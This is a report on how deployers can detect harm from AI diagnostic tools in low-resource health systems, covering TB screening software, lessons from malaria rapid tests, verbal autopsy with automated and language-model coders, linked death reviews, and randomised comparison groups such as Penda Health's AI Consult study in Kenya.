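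Staff would notice this update because the laboratory would suddenly have too much work. An update that lowered the scores would be more dangerous. The laboratory would have less work and the share of positive tests would probably rise, so the programme might conclude that the software had improved when it was in fact missing more people. Codlin and colleagues could not measure how often either version misses TB in ordinary screening, because nearly all the people in their collection had X-rays that a radiologist had already found suspicious.

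#### What WHO asks programmes to do

WHO recommends this software for screening people aged 15 and over, but has not set a universal threshold. In June 2025 it announced that six products met its standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* lists as a drawback that the software it assessed can't detect lung diseases other than TB, so a patient correctly cleared of TB may still have another lung disease.

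*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) summarises WHO's advice on local checks. Before relying on a threshold, a programme should run a short study among the people it normally screens to confirm that the threshold gives the intended sensitivity. It should also track software versions and repeat the check after any substantial update. WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), a draft specification for manufacturers, leaves the separate question of whether the software benefits patients to health ministries and programme managers.

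Chen and colleagues are more specific about the people the software clears. They advise testing everyone in a local study, or at least a random sample of the cleared group with suitable weighting. They also recommend running a new version alongside the old one before switching, and having a plan to switch back.

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* includes the option of having a person re-read every flagged X-ray and, for example, 10% of the others. This costs less than sputum tests and will catch some obvious mistakes. But in the worked example, the 893 re-read images would include, on average, only two of the 20 missed cases, and the reader could recognise only disease that is visible on an X-ray.

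Tuberculosis often isn't visible on a chest X-ray. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* reports on a mobile programme that screened 9,914 people in rural South Africa and found 99 cases. A radiologist who did not know the test results read 19 of those 99 people's X-rays as normal. The programme found so many cases because it deliberately set a very low threshold. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* estimates that 13% of the people with TB in a South African study had neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray.

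Accuracy studies can leave such people out, usually because of the cost of testing them. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* left them out and acknowledges that its sensitivity and specificity figures are probably too high. In Kenya's national survey, about 8,000 of 62,000 participants had a sputum test, and *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* describes these tests as the main cost of such surveys.

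### How malaria tests failed unnoticed

Malaria programmes have already dealt with a diagnostic tool that missed patients while working as designed. Many rapid malaria tests detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* normally makes. Some parasites have lost the gene for it, so someone infected with one of them can get a normal-looking negative result and go home untreated.

Eritrea introduced rapid malaria tests in 2006. In 2015 its malaria programme investigated reports of false negatives and found no defective tests or user errors, according to *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*. But many of the samples contained parasites visible under a microscope and tested positive on products that detect a different protein.

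Researchers then examined the genes of parasites from 50 infected patients at two hospitals. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* reports that the HRP2 gene was missing from the parasites of 21 of 26 patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at the other. Tests that rely on HRP2 were negative for all of these patients. Eritrea switched to other tests.

The reports raised suspicion, but checking the negative results with another method revealed the cause. If laboratories had examined only the positive samples under a microscope, they would have found parasites in most of them and concluded that the tests were fine.

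WHO now has a standard protocol for finding these parasites and advises countries to change their tests if the missing gene causes false negatives in more than 5% of infections. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* estimated that share at 9.7% in the border areas it studied. *Widespread pfhrp2/3 deletions and HRP2-based false-negative results in southern Ethiopia* followed the protocol elsewhere in the country and found that the rapid test missed 47 of 249 infections confirmed by both microscopy and a genetic test, though the missing gene may not have caused all of these misses.

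Researchers first identified such parasites in Peru in 2010, but *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that they were already circulating in Ethiopia in 2009, before these tests were in wide use there. The tests may therefore have missed some patients' infections from the day they were introduced. Monitoring that looked only for a change from the first month would not have detected this problem.

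A TB programme could copy the 5% rule by deciding in advance what share of missed cases would make it change its threshold or product. The sampling is harder to copy. Malaria is common among patients with fever, but a programme that finds TB in 1% of people would have to screen about 25,000 to study 250 cases. It can instead start with people whom hospitals have diagnosed without the software, and run the software on their X-rays. If the software detects TB in 80 of 100 such patients, the margin of error on its sensitivity is about eight percentage points either way. Hospital patients usually have more advanced disease, which is easier to see, so this check will overstate the software's sensitivity in screening, but a poor result would still be a clear warning.

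### Phone calls and repeat visits

Telephone follow-up works best for illnesses that get better or worse within days. If an advice tool told a mother that her child could stay at home, a call three days later can reveal whether the child recovered.

Calls are much less useful for TB, because over 60% of people with the disease report no cough, according to *Bridging the analog divide*.

Medical researchers have also used follow-up as a substitute for testing. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up. According to the article, using a weaker check for patients with negative results makes a test look more accurate than it is.

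Patients who can't be reached may account for more of the bad outcomes than those who can. Suppose callers try to reach the parents of 1,000 children whom the tool had cleared to stay at home. They reach 700, and 35 of those (5%) report that their child got worse. If the other 300 children did equally well, about 50 of the 1,000 got worse. But if staff visit a random 60 of the 300 homes and find that 12 children (20%) got worse, the estimate for the whole group rises to 95.

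The calls would take one worker about a month at ten minutes per person. The visits would take another 12 working days at five homes a day, but they would nearly double the estimate. A programme with little money should therefore make fewer calls and keep some money for visits.

Repeat testing is also worthwhile for people whom the AI flagged but the laboratory cleared. In a Nigerian programme, according to *Diagnosing asymptomatic tuberculosis*, staff followed up people with very high X-ray scores and a negative first sputum test, and found 11 more cases. Counting those 11 as false alarms would have underestimated the software's accuracy. Such follow-up can take a long time. *Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey* reports a median follow-up of nine months for people in Zambia and South Africa who had abnormal X-rays but no evidence of TB.

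### Unannounced standardised patients

A standardised patient is a trained actor who visits a clinic, describes a fixed set of symptoms and afterwards writes down what the staff asked, tested and prescribed. The right treatment is known in advance, and the method doesn't depend on the clinic's own notes. Researchers have used such visits to study antibiotic overuse in India, China and Kenya. To check an AI tool, a deployer could proceed as follows:

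1. Choose a few conditions that a healthy person can describe convincingly, and agree on the correct care for each.
2. Ask clinics to consent to visits at some point in the next six months, without giving dates.
3. Send the same case to many clinics, and record whether the staff used the AI.
4. Compare the actor's account with the AI's log, to see whether the health worker left out a symptom, the AI gave bad advice or the health worker ignored good advice.

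Step 4 is the main advantage over reviewing notes. If the actor mentioned night sweats but they aren't in the log, the AI never had the information it needed.

Each visit is expensive because it requires training, travel and fees, and it takes up a consultation that a real patient could have used. With 100 visits and correct care in 70% of them, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. As with expert review, it takes 59 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in 5% of visits. In a small village, staff may also realise that an unfamiliar patient is an actor.

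Standardised patients are actors, and they can't fake a shadow on a lung, anaemia or a sick baby, so they are nearly useless for checking whether X-ray software misses disease. They must also have a safe way to refuse injections and other risky treatment. For a text-message advice line, the deployer can send scripted questions from ordinary phone numbers, which costs far less and checks the human agents as well as the software. The deployer should limit the number of urgent questions and send them at quiet times, so that real emergencies don't have to wait.

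### Treating the people who were missed

Anyone who looks for missed patients has a duty to treat those they find. In Kano, a physician treated every patient during the visit and later flagged test results that needed action. A monitoring programme should arrange the same care before it takes the first sample, set aside money for treatment and transport, and name a person to contact patients. Its consent form should explain that a new test may contradict the earlier result.

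The duty also covers people outside the sample. In the worked example, the programme found five cases among 300 people with borderline scores, which implies about ten more among the 630 it did not test. Finding them would take about 60 tests per case, compared with 13 among people the software flagged. Sung and colleagues considered thresholds at which it would take 50 or 100 tests to find one more case, so 60 is not obviously too many. A programme that can afford the tests should call those 630 people back and lower its threshold. If it can't, it should at least tell people with borderline scores that the X-ray did not rule out TB, and test them free of charge if they fall ill.

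## Verbal autopsy

When someone dies at home, the relatives may be the only people who know how the illness progressed. In a verbal autopsy, a trained interviewer asks them about it, and physicians or a computer program use the answers to assign a probable cause of death.

WHO estimates that 61 million people died in 2023 and that countries reported a cause for only about a third of the deaths, leaving some 40 million without a reported cause. The number without a doctor's certificate may be higher, because a reported cause doesn't always come from a doctor.

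Researchers developed verbal autopsy to learn what people in a district or country die of. It is fairly accurate for populations but often wrong about individual deaths, so a deployer looking for an AI tool's errors has to combine verbal autopsy with the tool's log.

### From the death to the cause

First, somebody has to report the death. In Mozambique, a national programme called COMSA records pregnancies and deaths in 700 areas of about 300 households each. An interviewer visits the family after a period of mourning.

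*Estimating causes of death where there is no medical certification* (Chandramohan, Fottrell and colleagues, 2022) describes WHO's 2022 questionnaire, which has separate versions for newborns, children and adults. The family first tells the story in its own words. The interviewer then asks specific questions about symptoms, how long they lasted and what care the person received. The adult version has 179 items, but the interviewer skips those that don't apply. With the previous questionnaire, half of the interviews about adults took 32 minutes or less.

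In the traditional method, two physicians read the interview separately and each choose a cause of death. If they disagree, they may see each other's reasons and reconsider, and a senior physician settles any remaining dispute. *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies* (Rao, Kalter and colleagues, 2026) puts the reading time at about 15 minutes per record and estimates that a rural doctor could fit in three or four records a week.

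Computer programs are faster. The most widely used, InterVA, starts with how common each cause of death is, then adjusts for each symptom the family reports. Suppose a child died after a fever with fast breathing, and only three causes are possible. The percentages in this example are invented.

| Cause | Share of child deaths | Had fever | Had fast breathing | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
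| Malaria | 40% | 90% | 30% | 0.108 | 27% |
| Pneumonia | 40% | 80% | 90% | 0.288 | 71% |
| Diarrhoea | 20% | 40% | 10% | 0.008 | 2% |

Each product is the first three percentages multiplied together. Dividing each product by their total, 0.404, gives the probability of each cause, and the program chooses pneumonia. If the mother also mentions convulsions, which occur in 50% of the malaria deaths and 10% of the others, the probability of malaria rises to 65% and that of pneumonia falls to 34%. One forgotten symptom can therefore change the result.

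InterVA's probabilities come from physicians' judgement. A related program, InSilicoVA, can use the same probabilities, but it also treats the absence of a symptom as evidence and calculates how uncertain its answer is. Tariff, a third method, uses data from hospital deaths. It scores each symptom for each cause by how strongly the two were associated in those deaths, then adds up each cause's scores and ranks the causes.

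### How often the assigned cause is right

Researchers mostly judge these methods by how well they estimate each cause's share of all deaths. The usual measure is cause-specific mortality fraction accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (sum of the errors in all the shares) / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

Suppose malaria causes 50% of deaths, pneumonia 30% and diarrhoea 20%, but the estimates from interviews are 40%, 40% and 20%. The errors add up to 20 percentage points. The largest possible total is 160 points, reached by assigning every death to diarrhoea, so the accuracy is 1 − 20/160, or about 0.88. A method can get the maximum score of 1 and still be wrong about many people, because ten malaria deaths coded as pneumonia cancel ten pneumonia deaths coded as malaria.

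To test the methods, the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium (PHMRC) collected interviews about more than 12,000 people who had died in hospitals in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. Clinical and laboratory records gave a reliable cause for each death. *Using verbal autopsy to measure causes of death* (Murray, Lozano and colleagues, 2014) found that, for adults, Tariff and two other automated methods scored about 0.77, physicians 0.68 and InterVA 0.63.

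A randomised trial in 117 Indian villages contradicted that ranking. *Automated versus physician assignment of cause of death for verbal autopsies* (Jha, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned 9,374 deaths to coding by physicians or by six programs, so the two groups should have had nearly the same mix of causes. For adults, InterVA's results matched the physicians' with a score of 0.80, while SmartVA, the software that applies Tariff, scored 0.57. SmartVA could not determine a cause for 40% of adult deaths, compared with under 2% for the physicians. InSilicoVA, when it used the PHMRC data, attributed 28% of adult deaths to road accidents, while the physicians attributed 6%.

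The programs also disagreed with one another. On average, two programs assigned an adult the same cause of death only 30% of the time, while two physicians initially agreed on 83% of adults.

The choice of test deaths probably explains much of the contradiction. Tariff was trained on PHMRC hospital deaths, so it had an advantage when researchers tested it on more of them. People who die at home in a village have different diseases, and their families describe the illnesses differently. But the Indian trial had no independent evidence of the true causes. If two physicians both mistake malaria for pneumonia, they agree, and the trial counts a program's correct diagnosis of malaria as an error.

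#### Checking against tissue samples

CHAMPS, a research network in Africa and South Asia, has better evidence on stillbirths and deaths of children under five. With the parents' consent, its staff use needles to take small samples from organs such as the lungs, liver and brain, usually within a day of the death. Laboratories test the samples for infections and look for damaged tissue. A panel of experts then decides the cause from the laboratory results, the medical records and the interview. Because the panel also reads the interview, comparing its decisions with those of verbal autopsy may slightly overstate verbal autopsy's accuracy.

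The results are still poor. *Comparison of causes of stillbirth and child deaths* reports a concordance of 0.75 between InterVA and the panels, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rates this as poor. *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares three programs with the panels' decisions on 1,379 newborn deaths. The programs identified 62% to 85% of deaths from premature birth but only 12% to 22% of those from sepsis and similar infections.

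Some of these errors came from the design of the programs. One program, EAVA, checks causes in a fixed order and assigns the first that fits. Of 61 newborns who died of such infections, 37 met EAVA's criteria for sepsis. It assigned sepsis to only two of them because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause earlier in the order. Other errors came from the interviews. EAVA cannot identify a lack of oxygen at birth without an answer on how soon the baby cried. In one group of such deaths, that answer was missing for 7 of 20 babies in Kenya and 11 of 17 in South Africa.

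### Correcting the totals

If researchers know how often a program confuses each cause with the others, they can correct its totals. They put the error rates in a misclassification matrix, with a row for each true cause and a column for each assigned cause. This invented example has only two causes:

| True cause | Coded as sepsis | Coded as premature birth |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 30% | 70% |
| Premature birth | 10% | 90% |

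Suppose the program attributes 20% of newborn deaths to sepsis. If the true share is p, then 0.3p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.2, so p is 50%. The same method works for more causes, with more equations.

The correction can be large. In Mozambique, three programs together attributed 26% of 1,192 newborn deaths to sepsis and similar infections. After Pramanik and colleagues corrected for the programs' errors, the estimate rose to 58% (95% interval 47% to 68%). A health ministry that relied on the uncorrected figure could badly underfund the treatment of infections.

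The corrected figure is less precise because the correction magnifies chance variation. In the two-cause example, a rise in the observed share from 20% to 22% would raise the estimate from 50% to 60%. The method also assumes that a program makes the same errors on deaths in ordinary homes as on the CHAMPS deaths, most of which happened in hospitals. Error rates differ widely even between CHAMPS countries. EAVA recognised 6% of newborn infection deaths in South Africa and 31% in Kenya.

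The main drawback of the correction for finding an AI tool's mistakes is that it changes only the totals. It can show that the program must have missed hundreds of babies' deaths from sepsis, but not which ones.

### Language models as coders

InterVA and InSilicoVA use only the answers to fixed questions. A language model can also use the family's own account, which may include the order of events and the reasons for a delay in seeking care.

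In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 the interviews for 11,978 of the PHMRC deaths. It chose the right cause for 48.6% of adults, 50.5% of children and 53.5% of newborns, about 5 to 10 percentage points better than older methods. It recognised over 90% of maternal deaths but often confused heart attacks with strokes. Accuracy rose from 49% for the shortest accounts to 63% for the longest, so writing down more of what the family says may help as much as using a better model.

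Language models look much better when judged against physicians' diagnoses. *Computer assisted verbal autopsy* (Wen, Assalif and colleagues, 2025) tested five models and programs on 6,939 deaths in Sierra Leone. GPT-5 scored 0.90 for estimating the share of deaths from each cause, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the others. For individual deaths, GPT-5 scored 0.71 and InterVA and InSilicoVA both scored 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the test included only deaths on which two physicians had agreed from the start, which left out the hardest 42%. GPT-5 also read the same accounts as the physicians, so they could all have made the same mistake.

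Tissue samples provide a harder test. *Comparison of verbal autopsy using a large language model* (Carshon-Marsh, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used CHAMPS deaths from six African countries, including those of 130 children who died of malaria.

| Method | Malaria deaths recognised | Accuracy for the shares of all causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 (46%) | 0.36 |
| InSilicoVA | 39 (30%) | 0.07 |
| InterVA | 30 (23%) | 0.08 |

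GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, did best but still missed more than half of the malaria deaths. It might have done better with the families' own words, but the researchers had only the answers to fixed questions, which they turned into short texts.

The paper also reports a specificity of 97% for GPT-4o on malaria, which is probably too high. It says that only 37% of the deaths GPT-4o labelled as malaria were caused by malaria, which implies about 102 false labels. That number is consistent with 97% specificity only if the calculation includes newborns and stillbirths, none of whom died of malaria. Among the 732 older children who died of other causes, specificity could be as low as 86%.

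#### Getting valid estimates from imperfect predictions

A model's errors distort estimates less if researchers know the true cause of some of the deaths. Prediction-powered inference uses experts' answers to correct an AI reviewer's grades. In *From Narratives to Numbers*, Fan, Visokay and colleagues (2024) extended this method to outcomes with several categories, such as cause of death. In their main example, they kept the true causes for 20% of the PHMRC deaths in Uttar Pradesh, India, and used language models or simpler programs to predict the rest from the families' accounts. They then estimated how the cause of death varied with age.

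Some of the simpler programs gave badly wrong estimates when the researchers treated their predictions as facts. After the correction, the estimates were close to the truth with both GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and a simple program that was right 63% of the time. GPT-4 cost about $3,000 to run and the simple programs almost nothing, so a ministry with little money should probably spend it on establishing the true cause of more deaths.

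GPT-4 usefully declined to classify 1,503 of 6,763 accounts. The researchers read these and found nothing in them that pointed to a cause of death. The most common one recorded only that the interviewee had thanked the interviewer.

### Looking for an AI's effect in a district's deaths

Verbal autopsy would rarely detect an AI tool's harmful errors if it were used in the simplest way, which is to watch whether deaths from the relevant cause increase after clinics start using the tool. Suppose a district of about 200,000 people has 1,400 deaths a year, 70 of them from a disease that the AI is supposed to recognise. Verbal autopsy has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97% for that disease, and the AI's errors cause ten extra deaths in a year.

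| | Without the AI's errors | With ten extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from the disease | 70 | 80 |
| Correctly coded (60%) | 42 | 48 |
| Deaths from other causes | 1,330 | 1,330 |
| Wrongly coded as the disease (3%) | 40 | 40 |
| Total coded as the disease | 82 | 88 |

The count rises by six. Nobody would notice, because a count of about 82 typically varies by about nine (the square root of 82) from year to year by chance. Even if the district knew its normal count exactly, an alarm with a 5% risk of going off falsely would need about 40 extra deaths a year to have an 80% chance of going off. Deaths from the disease would then be more than half again as high as before.

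Correcting for misclassification doesn't help. On average, it would turn 82 and 88 back into the true 70 and 80, but it would also increase the chance variation from about 9 deaths to about 16. If specificity were 86% instead of 97%, as it may have been for GPT-4o and malaria, about 186 deaths from other causes would be mislabelled, and the ten extra deaths would be even harder to detect.

A national programme counts more deaths, but a tool that only some clinics use will affect only a small share of them. A rise in deaths could also have many other causes, such as a bad malaria season or a drug shortage.

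### Starting from the people the AI advised

A linked design looks only at people who died soon after the AI had a part in their care. Suppose 60 of the district's deaths came within 30 days of an AI-assisted visit, including the ten that the AI's errors caused. Those ten were lost among 1,400 deaths, but they are one in six of the 60. The design could work like this:

1. When a community health worker reports a death, someone asks the family whether the person had visited a clinic or used the advice line in the previous 30 days. At two minutes per family, this takes about 47 hours a year for 1,400 deaths.
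2. If the answer is yes, staff look for the visit in the AI's log, using the encounter number or, for an advice line, the phone number.
3. An interviewer visits the family and goes through WHO's questionnaire, with extra questions about the visit and what happened afterwards.
4. A panel of clinicians reads the interview and decides on the probable cause of death and what good care would have been.
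5. The panel then opens the AI's log and compares it with the interview.

The extra questions in step 3 make the interview a *social autopsy*, which covers how the family looked for care and what got in the way. Interviewers in Freetown, Sierra Leone, asked families about care-seeking and their own opinions for *Engaging communities in collecting and using results from verbal autopsies*. For an AI tool, useful questions include what the family told the nurse, what advice they received, whether they followed it and, if not, why. WHO's questionnaire already covers some of the treatment before death. According to *Adapting the 2022 WHO verbal autopsy tool for use in Lagos State*, countries may add questions but should not remove any. The coding programs ignore added questions, so a person has to read the answers to them.

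Suppose a child with malaria died at home two days after a clinic visit. The panel could find any of these:

| What the interview and the log show | Where the care failed |
|---|---|
| The mother mentioned convulsions, but they are not in the log | The nurse left out a danger sign |
| The log mentions convulsions, but the AI advised care at home | The AI gave dangerous advice |
| The AI advised sending the child to hospital, but nobody told the mother | The nurse ignored the advice or failed to pass it on |
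| The mother knew she should go to hospital but could not pay for transport | The advice was right, but the family could not follow it |

Verbal autopsy alone would give all four children the same cause of death. The comparison also depends less on identifying the exact cause, because sending home a child with convulsions is an error whether the child had malaria or meningitis.

#### What the linked design can detect

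If interviewers reach 80% of the families and the panel recognises half of the AI's fatal errors, the panel will find about four of the ten. The chance of finding none is 0.6¹⁰, or less than 1%. The panel will also wrongly blame the AI for some deaths. If it does this for 5% of the other 40 deaths it reviews, it will count about two false cases, so it needs a formal way to judge causation before it reports a total.

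Finding no errors would be only mildly reassuring. If a panel that recognises half of the AI's errors found none in 48 reviews, then by the rule of three, such errors could still have caused about one in eight of the deaths that followed AI-assisted visits.

The work is manageable. Two physicians would each need 15 hours a year to read 60 interviews, plus time for the logs and meetings. Coding every death in the district this way would take them 350 hours each.

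The 30-day window suits malaria, severe infections and childbirth, but someone with TB whom the software wrongly cleared may die many months later. The CHAMPS paper *Deaths with preceding hospitalisations within 180 days in eight countries* covers child deaths up to 180 days after a hospital stay. A TB programme would need a window at least that long, and would therefore have to review more deaths unrelated to the screening.

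The design also fails if the family doesn't know about the visit. A woman may have texted an advice line without telling anyone, so her husband would say she had sought no help. If the family agrees, staff can check her number against the log whatever the husband says.

CHAMPS has already done much of this for human care. *Clinicopathological discrepancies in the diagnoses of childhood causes of death* compared clinicians' diagnoses before children died with what panels found afterwards. *Adherence to Perinatal Asphyxia or Sepsis Management Guidelines* used medical records, family interviews and tissue samples to study whether newborns had received the recommended care. A deployer could use the AI's log in place of the clinician's notes. But tissue sampling needs well-equipped laboratories, so most deployers would have to rely on verbal autopsy interviews. The accuracy of these interviews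 in identifying causes of death doesn't show how well a panel would recognise an AI's mistakes.

### What maternal death reviews teach

In many countries, panels of midwives, doctors and managers review the deaths of mothers and newborns. They go through what happened before each death, identify what they could have done differently and recommend changes. WHO calls the full process maternal and perinatal death surveillance and response. Rao and colleagues note that physicians are preferable to computer programs when verbal autopsy is used for such audits.

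Fear of blame is a constant problem for these panels. A midwife who expects punishment may leave a delay out of the notes, or may not report the death at all. Panels therefore usually remove the names of staff and patients from the case summary, keep the discussion confidential, and focus on what went wrong in the system.

An AI tool gives people new ways to shift blame. The nurse can say she followed the software, and the developer can say the nurse typed in the wrong symptoms. The developer should supply the complete log and answer technical questions, but it should not choose the cases or vote on the findings. Managers should not use the findings to discipline the nurse, or other nurses will stop recording when they overrule the AI.

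Incomplete reporting is just as serious. Hospital reviews miss women who die at home, and a panel that sees only the deaths staff chose to report may never see the worst errors. The deployer should therefore publish how many deaths it expected, how many families reported a death, how many families it interviewed and how many deaths the panel reviewed. If the deployer expected 60 deaths and the panel reviewed 15, the panel's findings, like incident reports, can't show how often the AI causes harm.

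The panel should assign each recommendation to a named person with a deadline, and review it at the next meeting. If the AI could repeat a dangerous answer tomorrow, the panel's chair needs a way to have it blocked the same day.

### Memory, grief and consent

Families may forget details of a death before they are interviewed. In the Indian trial, the deaths had happened an average of 3.2 years before the interview, although the results were similar for deaths in the previous year. In *Determining causes of death through an abridged verbal autopsy tool*, a pilot study in Kolkata, interviewers asked about deaths from at least a year and a half earlier.

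Such delays may be acceptable for establishing a cause of death, since few parents forget that their child had convulsions, but they are much riskier for establishing the exact advice a nurse gave. Relatives may also come to remember the warning as clearer, or the nurse as more careless, than they really were. For a linked design, the interview should therefore take place within a few months. The interviewer should speak to the person who went to the clinic and ask to see any messages, result slips and medicine packets. The AI's log doesn't change with time, so researchers can use it to confirm what the software advised, but not what the nurse said aloud.

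Hindsight can also bias the panel's judgement, because almost any advice looks careless once the patient has died. One remedy is to mix in logs of similar patients who survived and have the panel rate all the advice before it learns who died.

The interview can be painful for the family. Fan and colleagues describe the fixed questions as emotionally taxing and suggest that using only the family's own account would shorten the interview. But the linked design would then miss symptoms that the family might not think to mention. One compromise is to let the family talk first and then ask only about the danger signs and the advice.

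Before relatives agree to an interview, they should know that a panel will compare their answers with the AI's records, who will see the results, and whether anyone will tell them what the panel concludes. CHAMPS tells families the cause of death its panels find. If an AI programme's panel finds a serious error, hiding it from the family would be hard to justify. Whoever tells the family should be trained to do so, and must not suggest that the mother could have saved her child by ignoring the nurse.

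A family may then want compensation. Rao and colleagues advise that verbal autopsy diagnoses are suitable for health policy and research but not for legal purposes, and that governments should make this clear from the start. Keeping the diagnoses out of legal proceedings protects staff who speak openly to the panel. But the family still needs somewhere to complain, and it should not lose any legal rights by taking part in an interview.

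Deaths are also only a small part of the harm an AI can do. Suppose an advice tool wrongly sends home 500 seriously ill people and 2% of them die. Perfect verbal autopsies would find the ten deaths but miss the other 490 errors, some of which may have left people disabled. Errors by an eye-screening tool could leave hundreds of people blind without causing a single death. Interviewers can ask patients who survived an emergency admission most of the same questions, and these patients can describe what happened first-hand.

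### When an AI also assigns the cause

Like an AI reviewer, a language model that assigns causes of death may make the same errors as the advice tool. If both mistake a child's malaria for pneumonia, the records will show that the child died of pneumonia despite receiving the right treatment.

This can happen even if the two models have nothing in common, because the first AI's diagnosis can get into the interview. The nurse tells the mother that her child has pneumonia, the mother repeats this to the interviewer, and the clinic's prescription seems to confirm it. A physician who reads the interview could make the same mistake as a program.

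The deployer can reduce the problem by having physicians choose a cause from the symptoms alone before they see the clinic's diagnosis and treatment. Similarly, physicians using the coding platform in Sierra Leone enter their own choice before they see the suggestions of GPT-4, InterVA and InSilicoVA, and may then change it. The deployer should keep both the first and the final choice, since a physician who switches to the AI's answer is no longer an independent check on it.

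If there are too many deaths for physicians to review them all, they should at least code a random sample. A few tissue samples from a nearby research site would be better evidence, because laboratory findings don't depend on the AI's diagnosis or the family's memory.

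## Separating harm done by the AI from harm that would have happened anyway

A panel that reviews a death can often tell that the AI's advice was wrong, but seldom whether the patient would have lived with better advice. Where many patients would die anyway, even a large number of extra deaths can go unnoticed.

The FEAST trial in East Africa shows how this happens with an ordinary medical treatment. *WHO guidelines on fluid resuscitation in children* (Kiguli, Akech and colleagues, 2014) describes how six hospitals treated 3,141 feverish children who were in shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation. Doctors gave a randomly chosen two-thirds of them a rapid infusion of fluid, the recommended treatment. Of the 2,097 children who received it, 221 (10.5%) died within 48 hours, compared with 76 of the 1,044 who did not (7.3%).

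At the lower rate, about 153 of the 2,097 children would have died anyway, so the treatment probably caused about 68 of the 221 deaths. Nobody could tell which 68 from the children's files. The treatment even seemed to work. *Exploring mechanisms of excess mortality with early fluid resuscitation* (Maitland, George and colleagues, 2013) reports that shock had cleared within an hour in 43% of the treated children and 32% of the others. Most of the extra deaths came from a collapse of the circulation, which is also how shock kills, rather than from fluid in the lungs or swelling of the brain, as the researchers had expected.

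### Ways to get a comparison group

A deployer can randomly choose which patients, clinicians or clinics get an AI tool. Randomising patients needs the fewest people, but a nurse who has read the AI's advice about one child may remember it when treating the next. Randomising clinicians reduces this problem, although colleagues can still tell one another what they learned from the AI. This spillover makes the groups more alike, so it can hide harm as well as benefit.

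A ministry that can't equip every clinic at once can choose the order by lottery and compare clinics with and without the AI tool in the same month. Suppose the tool reaches some clinics in April, just as the malaria season starts, and treatment failures there rise from 2.0% to 3.0% of visits, while failures at the clinics still waiting rise from 2.0% to 2.8%. The season probably explains most of the increase, which would look like harm from the AI without the waiting clinics for comparison. The ministry can make this comparison only until the last clinic gets the tool.

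After that, the deployer can keep a small random group of visits without the tool. With 100,000 visits a year, a 5% group would contain 5,000 visits. Following up those patients and 5,000 who had the tool would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in treatment failures from 2.0% to about 2.9%.

Such a group also helps when the AI is right. If a nurse sends a child to hospital because the AI warned of danger, and the child recovers, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. A developer who retrains the AI on those records may teach it that similar children are safe. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues recommend retraining only on patients whose care the AI did not influence, in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024).

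### The objection to withholding a tool

A clinician is supposed to do the best for each patient, which includes using any helpful tool available. Patients in the group without the AI give up a possible benefit for the sake of others, usually without being asked. Asking for volunteers would respect their choice, but Chislett and colleagues point out that volunteers differ from other patients, which could make the comparison misleading. They add that consent does not excuse exposing people to serious harm.

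They reply that refusing to keep such a group also harms patients, because the AI gradually becomes less accurate and everyone who depends on it gets worse predictions. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) makes the same argument but accepts that withholding a tool is easier to justify for some conditions, such as tooth decay, which is not life-threatening and which dentists usually find without help.

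Both papers are about tools that are known to help. The case for a comparison group is stronger when nobody knows whether a tool helps, as is usually the case when a ministry brings one into a new country. In FEAST, the children who went without the recommended treatment did better than those who received it. In a staggered rollout, choosing at random which clinics get the tool first is even easier to defend, because some clinics would have had to wait anyway.

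The objection to leaving patients without a tool remains strong if good evidence shows that the tool prevents deaths and the clinic has no substitute. The deployer should then compare two versions of the tool, or two thresholds, instead of leaving anyone without it. In every design, patients without the AI should have access to the same tests and treatments as everyone else.

### AI Consult in Kenya: what the notes showed

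The best evidence on an AI tool in low-resource clinics comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert.

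In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* compares 39,849 visits with and without it. Physicians reviewed the notes from a random 5,666 of these visits without knowing which had used the AI. In visits after Penda began actively coaching staff to use the tool, the reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with 57% without it.

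The software also ran silently for the comparison group and logged alerts that no clinician saw. At first, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The share later fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the comparison group, which shows that clinicians had begun to act on the advice.

Silent running raises an ethical problem. In the comparison group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the hidden software had raised several red alerts. A deployer could have someone read the most urgent hidden alerts each day and call those patients back, but this would give the comparison group part of the tool's benefit.

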